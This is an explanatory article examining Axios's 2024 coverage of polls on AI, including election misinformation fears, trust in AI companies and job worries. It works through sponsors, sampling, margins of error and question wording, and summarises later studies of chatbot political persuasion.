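# Axios reporting on AI opinion polls in the 2024 US election year

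## Which AI polls did Axios report in 2024, and how should they be read?

Axios is a US news organisation known for very short stories. Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, who had worked together at Politico, founded it in 2016, and Cox Enterprises bought it in 2022. Its writers break stories into bullet points under recurring labels, including "Why it matters" for a story's importance, "By the numbers" for statistics and "Go deeper" for links. Axios calls this style Smart Brevity. Its morning newsletter of 22 May 2024 opened with a word count (1,390) and a reading time (five minutes) (Axios, 2024). Axios also has local editions in cities such as Seattle, alongside its national site and newsletters, and sells Axios Pro, a subscription service for people who closely follow policy and business deals.

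Polls suit Axios's bulleted format because a percentage makes a good bullet point. The details of how a pollster got the percentage take more room, and several of the AI stories Axios published in 2024 omit some or all of them.

### The stories and who was behind the polls

A poll story can involve up to three parties: the pollster who does the interviewing, the sponsor who wants the poll done, and the outlet that reports it. Readers easily mix up the first two, but the pollster's name alone is a poor guide to who chose the subject. In September 2023, Axios (2023) reported an AI poll that Morning Consult, a commercial polling firm, ran under Axios' name. In February 2024 the firm surveyed 2,132 adults for a university, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse 2024* (2024). Morning Consult's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from an October survey for a technology trade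 association, and in November the firm polled for another, TechNet.

Two of Axios' 2024 stories used polls that carried its name. *Americans blame politicians for misinformation*, published on 26 September, reported results from Axios Vibes, a series of surveys that The Harris Poll ran for Axios during the year. *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* drew on the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations.

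Axios' *Workers worry ChatGPT and AI could replace jobs, survey finds* reported on a survey from Washington State University. Universities have no product to defend in a debate on AI rules, but they have other interests. The interim dean of the university's business school told Axios that the results showed a need for more AI training, which business schools provide.

The other sponsors had a more direct stake. Edelman, the source for Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board*, is a communications firm that advises companies on their reputations. Axios named Edelman without describing its business, but it did identify TechNet as an industry group when it reported a TechNet poll to Axios Pro subscribers in December. The sponsors' stake is harder to judge for Axios' *AI isn't a daily habit yet for teens, young adults* (2024), because they were the nonprofit Hopelab, a research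 centre at Harvard and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology.

| Date (2024) | Edition | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Field dates | Margin (points) | Did Axios get the data first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Axios Seattle | Not named | Washington State University | 1,200 US professionals | 28 Nov–16 Dec 2023 | Not printed | No such claim |
| 5 March | Axios, national | Edelman | Edelman | Not printed | Not printed | Not printed | Yes, "shared first" |
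| 23 May | Axios, national | The Harris Poll | Axios and Harris | Not in the story | Not in the story | Not in the story | Axios' own poll |
| 3 June | Axios, national | Not named | Common Sense Media, Hopelab, Harvard centre | 1,274 people aged 14–22 | Oct–Nov 2023 | Not printed | Yes, "shared exclusively" |
| 26 September | Axios, national | The Harris Poll | Axios | 2,122 adults | 12–14 Sept 2024 | ±2.6 | Axios' own poll |
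| 16 December | Axios Pro | Morning Consult | TechNet | 4,005 adults | 21–24 Nov 2024 | ±2 | "Shared with Axios", no claim to be first |

A search by month, edition and pollster found these stories. A complete count would probably be higher, especially for Axios Pro, whose stories are behind a paywall. The table leaves out stories that mention AI only in passing, such as Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). It also leaves out a Gallup poll whose interviews ended on 4 December 2024, because Axios' story on it, *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), did not appear until January.

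Only the September and December stories give the sample size, field dates and margin of error. Axios Seattle and the June story give the sample size and dates but no margin of error. The text of the Edelman story includes none of the three. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's site puts the Edelman sample at 32,000 people worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many were American.

The text of the May story has no method details, but it links to a page where Axios (2024) described them at length. In January, Harris asked 6,273 Americans to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, which produced the list of 100. In March, it asked 16,500 people to rate two companies each, so about 325 people rated each company. In May, it put separate questions on brands and politics to two more samples, of 2,119 and 2,134 adults. Someone who read only the story would probably think all its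 figures came from a single survey.

A story's date can mislead readers about when its poll was conducted. The interviews for the February and June stories took place in late 2023, so the June figures on teenagers' AI use were more than six months old when Axios published them. The June story also carries a correction because Axios had reported the share of white respondents who used AI for schoolwork as the share of all respondents.

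### How an exclusive works

In an exclusive, a pollster or sponsor gives its data to one outlet before anyone else, and the two usually agree on when the story will run. The public release can follow within hours. Common Sense Media's *New Report Uncovers Young People’s Patterns of Use, Excitements, and Concerns* (2024) is dated 3 June, the same day as the Axios story.

The outlet gets news that its rivals do not have, at little cost, because someone else has paid for the interviews. It can also easily reuse a poll story. Axios (2024) led its 23 May AI+ newsletter with that day's story on trust in technology companies, although in that case the data were its own.

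The sponsor reaches an audience that includes people who write laws. It also gets a headline from a news organisation in place of a press release, and can keep using that headline afterwards. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, supplied the survey behind Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) and put the text of the story on its own website. Pollsters benefit similarly from polls they share with an outlet. Stagwell, the marketing group that owns The Harris Poll, invited readers of the 2024 reputation ranking to buy an in-depth analysis of a company's standing, and The Harris Poll was still using the 2026 edition to offer companies year-round tracking.

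Readers often see the first account of a poll before outside researchers have had a chance to look at the questions.

Sponsors also choose where to take their data. In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a non-profit that polls on AI and advocates a cautious approach to its development, gave Axios the figures for *Exclusive poll* (2023). A month later it was also the source for Axios' *How AI policy aligns with what voters want* (2023), which noted that the institute advocates political solutions to catastrophic risks from AI. But the institute shared its June 2024 poll with TIME, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024). A gap in Axios' coverage may therefore reflect a sponsor's choice of outlet as much as any editorial judgement.

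### Samples

How a pollster finds its respondents limits what the results can show. In a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random, so nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which commissioned a poll on AI and politics in April 2024, describes how the polling firm Ipsos recruits its panel. Ipsos draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses and invites the people who live there. It gives anyone without internet access a free tablet and a connection.

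Harris and Morning Consult generally use opt-in samples, which consist of people who volunteered for online surveys. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people's more and others' less until the sample resembles the population. Morning Consult weighted its October 2024 survey by age, gender, race, education and region. This corrects for a shortage of young men, for example, but not for differences that the weights don't measure. One such difference looks important for questions about AI, because people who answer online surveys for rewards are already comfortable online and may well use AI more than other people of the same age and education.

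Axios called the sample "nationally representative" in its note on the September survey but mentioned only "adults" in the December note. It did not explain in either note how the pollster recruited respondents.

### The margin of error, worked through

A margin of error is the range within which a result would probably vary through sampling chance alone. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of respondents, p is the share who gave a certain answer, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Pollsters normally set p at one half, which gives the widest range and simplifies the formula to 0.98/√n.

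The September Vibes survey included 2,122 adults. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.1 percentage points (0.98 divided by the square root of 2,122). Harris reported a margin of 2.6 points.

Weighting is the most likely reason for the gap. If a population is half young and half old, and a pollster reaches 20 young people and 80 old ones, each young person must count 2.5 times and each old person 0.625 times to restore the balance. Half of the result then depends on 20 people, so a few unusual answers among them can change it a lot. A standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In this example that is 10,000/156.25, or 64, so the poll of 100 people is only as precise as an unweighted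 poll of 64, and its margin of error grows from 9.8 points to about 12.3.

Statisticians call the ratio of the two sizes (here 100/64, about 1.6) the design effect, and the margin grows with its square root. Elon's poll had 1,020 respondents and a design effect of 1.08, which raises the simple margin of 3.1 points to the published 3.2. Axios printed no design effect for the Vibes survey, but dividing the reported margin of 2.6 points by the simple margin of 2.13 and squaring the result gives about 1.5. If weighting explains the whole gap, the 2,122 adults were about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,400. The same calculation for the survey's 1,837 registered voters, for whom Harris reported a margin of 2.8 points, also gives about 1.5.

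Sample size alone doesn't determine a poll's margin of error, even for probability panels. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 1,019 adults in the summer of 2024 and reported a margin of 4.0 points, according to the version of the story on TribLive. Elon's poll had one more respondent, but its margin was almost a full point smaller. TechNet's ±2 isn't evidence for or against this, because the simple formula gives 1.55 points for 4,005 people, which rounds to 2.

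Results for subgroups are less certain than results for the whole sample. In the Vibes survey, a group of 400 members of one party would have a margin of error of 4.9 points by the simple formula, and about 6 with weighting of the same strength. Axios reported results by party from that survey without saying how many people were in each party group.

Harris's note describes its 2.6 points as a "Bayesian credible interval" rather than a margin of error, because of the type of sample. An ordinary 95% margin of error means that if the pollster drew random samples repeatedly, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Harris surveyed volunteers, so there was no random draw to repeat. A Bayesian calculation starts with an assumption about which values are plausible, updates it with the survey answers, and produces a range that has a 95% probability of containing the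 true figure if the model is right. The model assumes that volunteers, once weighted, answer as a random sample would. With 2,000 people and a starting assumption that doesn't strongly favor any value, the result is almost the same as an ordinary margin of error. Harris's note also uses the term "95% confidence level", which is slightly confusing because it comes from frequentist rather than Bayesian statistics. Neither kind of range accounts for bad recruitment or a leading question.

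### Questions and sponsors

A rating question asks how worried or supportive someone is about one issue, while a ranking question makes people choose among several. The two can give opposite impressions of the same public, as happened in an Axios–Morning Consult poll that followed the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war in October 2023. According to the Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans*, 69% of adults were concerned about the development of AI, yet regulating it came 11th among 15 priorities, and 27% called it a top priority. Both results can be true because people can be concerned about AI and still consider other issues more important.

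The reverse mistake is to read a low ranking as a lack of worry. In the Vibes survey, people could name up to three concerns about misinformation, so someone quite anxious about AI may have picked three others. The Washington State survey also asked for a top three, and Axios Seattle's opening sentence reported the share who put job losses in their top three as the share who worry about them.

Sponsors can affect poll results through wording. Data for Progress' *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 80% of voters were concerned about deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) of politicians. The pollster had first given them a short description of how deepfakes make people appear to say things they never said. Some voters would have been concerned without the description, but the poll did not measure how many.

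Selective release is harder to detect because a sponsor owns its data and can publish only the helpful answers. None of the TechNet results that Axios printed measured worry about a harm from AI. TechNet may not have asked about this, it may have left the answers out, or Axios may have cut them for length. The remedy is to publish the full questionnaire with every result, as Pew Research Center (2025) did for its October 2024 survey of 5,273 workers, including the instructions on who should see each question.

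Two polls from mid-2024 presented much the same choice in very different words. In May America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling venture linked to the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit it. In June AIPI also asked people to choose between speed and caution, but its question linked caution to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A voter with no settled view could easily choose speed in one poll and caution in the other. Axios is not known to have reported either poll.

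## Did Americans expect AI to distort the election?

Morning Consult surveyed 2,203 American adults online for Axios on 10–13 August 2023, and 53% said that misinformation spread by AI would affect who won the 2024 presidential election. Frequent viewers of Fox, CNN and MSNBC broadly shared that view. About a third of adults also expected AI to make them less trusting of the results, with 47% of Donald Trump's supporters saying so compared with 27% of Joe Biden's.

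That gap probably has more to do with trust in elections than with AI. In April 2024, 83% of Democrats were confident that votes would be accurately cast and counted, while 60% of Republicans were not, according to Elon University's *New survey finds most Americans expect AI abuses will affect 2024 election*. The parties answered almost identically when a pollster asked about AI fakes without mentioning the vote count. In Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024), 56% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread fake or misleading information about the candidates.

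### The Axios Vibes survey

In September 2024 Harris asked people to name up to three top concerns about misinformation. Axios reported that the most common answer, at 51%, was politicians spreading it to control their supporters. AI deceiving people and social media companies failing to stop misinformation each got 35%, media personalities spreading revisionist claims got 34%, and foreign governments got 30%. The three middle answers are within the margin of error of each other, so the poll doesn't establish their order.

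John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that people used to worry about "China or Russia, fake ads or Facebook" and now worried about the campaigns. He may be right, but Axios printed no earlier answers to the same question, so the survey can't show a change. Politicians may have topped the list partly because Harris did the interviews while the Republican ticket was being criticized for baseless claims that immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. Even so, Republicans were almost as worried as Democrats and independents about politicians spreading misinformation.

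An AFP story on NDTV soon reported that 51% of Americans had identified politicians' falsehoods as "their top concern". It omitted that Harris had let people choose three concerns, so some of the 51% may have been more worried about AI.

Axios didn't break down the AI answer by party, but it reported that 58% of independents, 55% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats found it too difficult to tell true political news from false. If information from an unfamiliar source conflicted with their views, 41% of Republican voters would probably see it as biased and 20% as credible, while 26% of Democrats would consider it unreliable and 34% credible. About four in ten in each party would check it elsewhere first.

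The survey's most quotable number was the 54% who agreed with the statement "I've disengaged from politics because I can't tell what's true." Axios' *America's gullibility crisis* (2024) repeated it in October, in a story about conspiracy theories after that autumn's hurricanes. The number deserves some caution because the statement joins two claims, that a person has disengaged and that confusion is the reason, and because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. A more neutral question a few weeks earlier, in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024), gave a milder result. In that poll, 34% of adults found it difficult to know whether information about the election was true, 38% found it easy and 27% said neither. The statement about disengaging also doesn't mention AI, so the 54% can't show that AI drove anyone away from politics.

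### The same worry, rated alone

Rating questions about AI that year gave a different impression from the Vibes story, from which a reader could easily conclude that most Americans weren't bothered about AI in the election. Elon, Pew and AP-NORC all asked about AI in the election, as did Morning Consult in an October poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Morning Consult asked voters what they had seen rather than what they feared, and MacKenzie announced the result in *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They've Been Exposed to AI Misinformation*.

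| Poll | Interviews (2024) | Sample | Margin (points) | Finding on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University | 19–21 April | 1,020 adults, probability panel | ±3.2 | 78% expected at least one AI abuse to affect the outcome |
| AP-NORC | 29 July–8 August | 1,019 adults, probability panel | ±4.0 | 43% expected AI to make facts about the election harder to find, 16% easier |
| Pew Research Center | 26 August–2 September | 9,720 adults, probability panel; half got the AI questions | About ±1.4 for that half, before weighting | 57% extremely or very concerned about AI fakes |
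| Axios Vibes | 12–14 September | 2,122 adults, online | ±2.6 | 35% put AI among up to three top concerns |
| Morning Consult for ARI | 16–19 October | 2,001 registered voters | ±2 | 55% said they had been exposed to AI-generated fake information |

Searches by name found no Axios story on the Elon, Pew or ARI polls, and a more general search found none on the AP-NORC poll. Axios could still have mentioned any of these four briefly in a newsletter or Axios Pro story, since those are harder to find.

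Elon's 78% is the highest figure, partly because it combines answers about three abuses. The pollsters asked how likely each was to affect the outcome. Manipulating social media got 73%, fake information, video or audio 70%, and targeting some voters to persuade them not to vote 62%. Anyone who said "very" or "somewhat" likely to at least one counts towards the 78%, so adding abuses to the list can only raise the total. The questionnaire printed in Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024) puts the abuses after a series of questions about spotting faked photos, videos and audio, which may also have raised the figure. When asked earlier in the same interview whether AI would help or hurt the election process, only 39% said it would hurt, 5% said it would help, 17% expected little effect and 37% weren't sure.

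Only 4,878 of the 9,720 respondents to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153* (2024) got the AI questions, which is still a very large sample. Besides the 57% who were extremely or very concerned, another 25% were "somewhat" concerned, so a headline could have put the total at 82%. Asked how people would use AI in the campaign, 39% said mostly for bad purposes and 5% mostly for good. Concern varied much more by age than by party, with 68% of people aged 65 and over extremely or very concerned, against 48% of those under 30.

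Worry probably did not fade between Elon University's interviews in April and the Vibes survey in September. In September the Elon University Poll (2024) found that 80% of North Carolina voters thought the use of AI to manipulate social media would affect the outcome of the election, though that poll covered only one state.

The better explanation is that the 78% and 35% figures come from different questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, a voter might rate her worry about politicians at 9, social media companies at 8, foreign governments at 8 and AI at 7. With these same views, she would count as worried if a pollster asked only about AI, but would leave AI out if asked for her top three concerns.

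Suppose the same 100 people had answered both questions, with 78 expecting an AI abuse to affect the outcome and 35 naming AI as a top concern. Even if all 35 were among the 78, another 43 would expect an AI abuse to affect the outcome but name other concerns. With less overlap, that number could be as high as 65.

The 35% also depends on how many options were on the list. If people chose three at random, each option would get 50% on a list of six but only 25% on a list of twelve. Axios printed five answers, which add up to 185 of a possible 300 points. People gave their remaining picks to options that Axios didn't print, or didn't use them. Without the full list, it's hard to say whether 35% is a lot.

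### What people said they had seen

ARI's president, Brad Carson, took the 55% as a measure of the AI misinformation in circulation and said "it's everywhere". But voters can only report fakes they recognise, and they may also report content that wasn't made with AI. In the Elon poll, 52% of adults weren't confident they could detect faked audio, 47% said the same of video and 45% of photos.

The poll's 55% could overstate or understate how many voters saw an AI fake. Suppose 20 voters in 100 saw one and half of them noticed. If 45 of the other 80 mistook an ordinary edited photo or a real but odd-looking video for AI, the poll would show 55% exposure when the truth was 20%. It would also show 55% if 90 in 100 saw a fake and 35 of them missed it. The poll can't distinguish between these cases, or between people who saw a fake in their feed and people who saw one in a news report about fakes.

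The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites another survey, in which 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw election content that they thought was AI-generated. The survey recorded voters' impressions. To measure their actual exposure, researchers would need records of what appeared on people's screens and a reliable way to tell which items AI had made.

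### Where the worry came from

If few people could be sure they had seen an AI fake, their worry probably came from somewhere else. To look for its source, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 US adults for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, published in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. When asked about the use of AI to spread misinformation during the election, 44.6% were very concerned and 38.8% somewhat concerned, a total of 83.4%.

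The researchers then tested whether concern was related to using AI tools or following news about AI. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as likely to be concerned as people who hadn't. People who followed AI news more often were more likely to be concerned, as were those who got such news from television. With age and several other traits held equal, the odds of being concerned were 47% higher for those television viewers (an odds ratio of 1.47). If 80% of other people were concerned, for example, the share among these viewers would be about 85%. The 95% range for the ratio runs from 1.03 to 2.11, so the true difference could be close to nothing. The link with television was strongest among people aged 65 and over.

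These are only correlations. Television may have made people anxious, but anxious people may also watch more news, or something the survey didn't measure may explain both. Yan and colleagues didn't examine what the programmes broadcast, and they warn that people misremember how much news they consume. They used a quota sample, in which the survey firm recruits a set number of people from each demographic group but doesn't choose them at random.

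The interviews took place in August 2023, the same month as those for the Axios–Morning Consult poll. Most Americans were therefore already worried five months before the campaign's best-known AI fake, when there were few examples to see.

A second possible source is the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. People who feel fairly safe themselves can still expect AI to swing an election by influencing others. Elon's figures fit this pattern well. In April 2024, 60% of adults were confident that they would get accurate news during the election, but only 29% were confident that most voters would. Similarly, 42% trusted their own ability to detect faked photos, while 16% trusted most voters to do so.

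### What AI did in 2024

The best-known fake came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A Democratic political consultant had commissioned the calls and said he did it to raise alarms about AI, according to Michigan Public (2024). The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

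Researchers had feared worse, such as a convincing fake released too close to the vote to be debunked. Michigan Public concluded in December that the expected wave of deceptive, targeted deepfakes hadn't really materialised. According to The Daily Beast, Axios had earlier observed that no significant AI-generated media followed the attempted assassination of Trump in July, although mislabelled and photoshopped images did circulate.

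Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, told PolitiFact that traditional formats were still more effective than AI. The R Street Institute adds that Trump won clearly and Kamala Harris conceded the next day, which left little room for fakes about the count. A disputed result might have properly tested the fear of such fakes.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay argue that the lack of disruption from AI was predictable. For AI misinformation to sway an election, it must add to the supply of falsehoods, reach people and then persuade them. Simon and Altay think most of it fails to reach people, because voters have limited attention and already face too many messages. They also argue that demand limits the consumption of falsehoods more than supply does. People who want false stories that suit their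 politics can already find plenty, and a photo with a false caption costs almost nothing to make.

Persuading voters is difficult even for those who get their attention. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had minimal impact. Simon and Altay conclude that other things mattered far more in recent elections, including politicians' willingness to lie, which was also the most common answer in the Vibes survey.

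Their case against the predictions of disaster is strong but mostly indirect. They infer that AI had a small effect because people are generally hard to persuade and there was no visible damage. They don't measure how many votes AI content changed, and much of their evidence concerns ads, which can't respond to what a voter says.

### Persuasion experiments since the election

Recent experiments suggest that chatbots' ability to answer back matters for persuasion. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured Harris or Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The scale measured how people rated the candidates, so the shift doesn't mean that 3.9% of them would have switched their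 votes.

Simon replied in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI's effect on elections would probably remain limited, because political views are hard to change and people are generally sceptical of political messages. He also noted that some of the most persuasive models in the newer experiments were among the least accurate.

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to dismiss chatbots' persuasive power. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared leading models with real campaign ads. All seven models were more persuasive than the ads in experiments with more than 19,000 participants, according to the summary in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). But if ads barely move anyone, a chatbot could beat them and still have little effect. *Artificial intelligence can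 persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured actions as well as attitudes. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. The conversations that changed attitudes most weren't reliably the ones that produced the most signatures, so studies that measure only attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

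Simon and Altay had already accepted that chatbots can persuade people, but they doubted whether people would talk politics with a campaign's chatbot without being paid by a researcher. These experiments don't settle that. Chatbots that seem politically biased may also be less persuasive, as the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) indicates.

Few Americans choose to get information about government or elections from AI chatbots, but the share is growing. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% of adults got information about the government from an AI chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. The share who went to a chatbot first to check election news rose from under 1% to 4%. The share who weren't confident that information from AI was reliable and factual fell from 64% to 49%. The share who felt more concerned than excited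 about AI's effect on how they get information fell from 52% to 47%, but that drop could be due to sampling error.

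## Did Americans trust AI companies, and did they fear for their jobs?

On 5 March 2024, Axios published "Public trust in AI is sinking across the board". It reported that trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 50% to 35% in the US and from 61% to 53% worldwide, according to data from the communications firm Edelman. The fall in the US was probably real, but trust had not fallen everywhere, and Axios mislabelled its figures for the US parties.

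### Edelman's figures

Edelman asked people how much they trusted businesses in the AI sector "to do what is right", on a nine-point scale. The firm counts only the top four points as trust, according to the notes in its *Insights for the Tech Sector* (2024). People who choose the midpoint aren't counted as trusting, so a 35% trust figure doesn't mean that the other 65% distrust AI companies.

The interviews were conducted online from 3 to 22 November 2023, with about 1,150 people in each of 28 countries, according to Edelman (2024). Only a fifth of respondents got the question about AI companies, including about 230 Americans. The margin of error for the Americans is about 6.5 points, assuming a simple random sample.

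Slides from Edelman (2024) give the yearly results behind Axios' numbers, with a gap in 2020.

| Trust in AI companies | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50% | 45% | 41% | 43% | 35% |
| Average of 22 countries | 61% | 56% | 57% | 53% | 53% |

Axios wrote that trust in AI companies was dropping around the world, but the worldwide average hadn't changed in the latest year. Axios also described trust in AI technology as dropping, but Edelman's slides have no earlier figures for comparison.

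In the US, eight points of the 15-point fall over five years came in the latest year. If Edelman's earlier samples were about the same size, chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of about nine points or more. The five-year fall is well past that threshold, but the latest year's fall is just short of it.

As for "across the board", trust in AI companies fell in 20 of the 24 countries for which Edelman has figures in both 2019 and 2024. Edelman marks the fall as statistically significant in only ten, all in western Europe or the Americas. Canada had the largest fall, at 21 points. Trust changed by no more than two points in China, India and Indonesia, and rose slightly in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

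Axios did report a divide between rich and developing countries later in the story. In nine rich countries, including the US, people who rejected the growing use of AI outnumbered those who accepted it by three to one, though the ratio in Sweden was closer to two to one. In countries such as India, China, Kenya and Nigeria, far more people accepted it than rejected it. On average, 45% of people in developed countries rejected the growing use of AI and 21% embraced it, compared with 25% and 40% in developing countries.

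The contrast is large, but an online survey may exaggerate it. In countries where many people are offline, online respondents are probably richer than average, and Edelman found that people with high incomes trusted AI more. Trust also fell about as steeply in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia as in the United States, so the decline didn't follow the same divide.

Axios mislabeled the party figures. It reported trust in AI companies as 38% among Democrats, 25% among independents and 24% among Republicans, but the firm's chief executive, Richard Edelman (2024), published the same three numbers as trust in AI technology, which was 30% among Americans as a whole. The figures also don't fit the 35% overall trust in AI companies, because nearly four in five respondents would have to be Democrats to produce that average. Axios' broader point that trust was low in every party holds for the technology,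 but its story contains no actual party figures for the companies.

Richard Edelman wrote his post after four days of presenting the findings in San Francisco and Seattle, where he told clients that they couldn't take acceptance of innovation for granted. His firm sells help with building trust, so it benefits when trust is low. That's no reason to think Edelman altered any numbers, and the same slides show that 61% of Americans trusted technology companies in general. But a five-year comparison made a much stronger story than a one-year comparison, which would have shown no change worldwide.

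### Less fear of harm, but little trust in business

A much larger US survey two months later found opinion of AI improving. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 5,835 adults from a probability panel between 29 April and 6 May 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 31% thought AI did more harm than good, down from 40% a year earlier. The margin of error was about two points in each year, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The full report (Gallup, 2024) shows that the share fell most among people aged 45 to 59, from 47% to 34%, and changed little among those under 30.

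Yet 77% had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, about the same as in 2023. Even if that group included everyone who thought AI did more harm than good, it also included another 46% of adults who didn't think so.

These answers are compatible because one question is about the technology and the other is about the people in charge of it. Someone can think that AI helps doctors read scans and still expect an insurer to use it to deny claims. Opinion of the technology hadn't become very favorable either, since 56% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good and only 13% said it does more good. A person who moves from "more harm" to "equal" has no particular reason to start trusting her bank or employer.

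Edelman asked about companies in the AI sector and Gallup about any business that uses AI, so their results don't contradict each other. Distrust of companies can be a reason to want regulation, but Gallup asked only about steps businesses themselves could take to ease concerns. People could pick up to two from a list, and 57% picked being open about how businesses use AI.

### The Axios Seattle story on jobs

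Axios Seattle ran the headline "Workers worry ChatGPT and AI could replace jobs, survey finds" on 9 February 2024. It reported that 48% of 1,200 professionals were concerned about being left behind in their careers and 32% put jobs becoming obsolete among their top three concerns about AI. Neither figure measures how many people feared that AI would replace them.

The 48% were concerned about being left behind if they had no chance to learn to use AI at work. Someone can worry about falling behind colleagues who use AI well and still expect their job to exist.

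The 32% chose an answer about AI making "some employees' jobs" obsolete, which could mean anyone's. In Washington State University's *AI & Business Readiness* (2024), slightly more respondents chose ethical problems (34%) and the security of organisational and employee data (33%), while a lack of oversight and the security of clients' data also got 32% each. The margin of error was about three points, so the five answers are effectively tied, and a headline about ethics would have had just as much support.

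The emphasis on lost jobs seems to have been Axios' choice. The university's press release, *Workers sound the alarm on AI workplace readiness* (2024), published two weeks earlier, opened with the 48% figure and didn't mention jobs becoming obsolete. It reported that 72% thought AI could be highly impactful in their industry if used appropriately. Axios left that figure out, although it noted that a quarter of workers described their employers as enthusiastic about AI.

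"Workers" in the headline is also too broad. The university and its polling partner, KRC Research, surveyed only people in management, professional or related occupations who worked at least 30 hours a week and used a computer or similar device for at least an hour a day, so the sample has no warehouse staff or cashiers. It includes 300 extra people from Washington, Oregon and Idaho, whom the researchers weighted down to the region's 4.2% share of the population, so the national results depend mainly on the other 900.

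Axios Seattle mentioned a Gallup survey in which a growing number of workers, "especially those college-educated", feared that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete, but it didn't say how many. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) put the share at 22%, up from 15% in 2021. Axios' *New office lingo* (2023) had reported the 22% five months before the Axios Seattle story. The word "especially" is true of the increase, since nearly all of it came from workers with degrees, who had only just become as worried as other workers.

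### Other people's jobs and one's own

Far more Americans feared for jobs in general than for their own. *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Heldrich Center for Workforce Development, Rutgers University, 2024) provides the clearest evidence, because the researchers asked the same people both questions. YouGov (2024) later found a smaller gap with different questions, as did Pew in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025).

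| Poll | Interviews | Who answered | The wider question | The personal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heldrich Center | 17–19 Nov 2023 | 737 people in the labour force, 677 of them employed; probability panel | 71% concerned about AI's impact on jobs | 30% concerned that their job or occupation would disappear |
| YouGov | 8–10 Aug 2024 | Employed people in a sample of 1,098 adult citizens; opt-in | 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry | 34% concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay |
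| Lin and Parker (Pew) | 7–13 Oct 2024 | 5,273 workers; probability panel | 52% worried about future use of AI in the workplace | 32% expected fewer job opportunities for themselves |

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without contradicting themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, both predictions would be right for nine in ten workers. The ten-year period in Gallup's question also matters, because an older worker may retire before it ends.

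Some of the gap has nothing to do with AI. The Heldrich Center also asked about job security without mentioning technology, and 67% were concerned for workers in general but only 41% for themselves, a gap of 26 points compared with 41 for AI. People seem to be more pessimistic about the country than about their own lives, and AI widens the difference, perhaps because most had heard about its effects on jobs without experiencing any. In YouGov's poll, 2% of Americans said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 71% didn't know anyone who had.

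YouGov's earlier polls fit this explanation. The share of employed people who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry rose from 29% in March 2023 to 48% in August 2024. The share concerned about their own job, hours or pay barely changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 34% in August 2024. Seventeen months of AI news seem to have changed people's expectations for their industry much more than for themselves.

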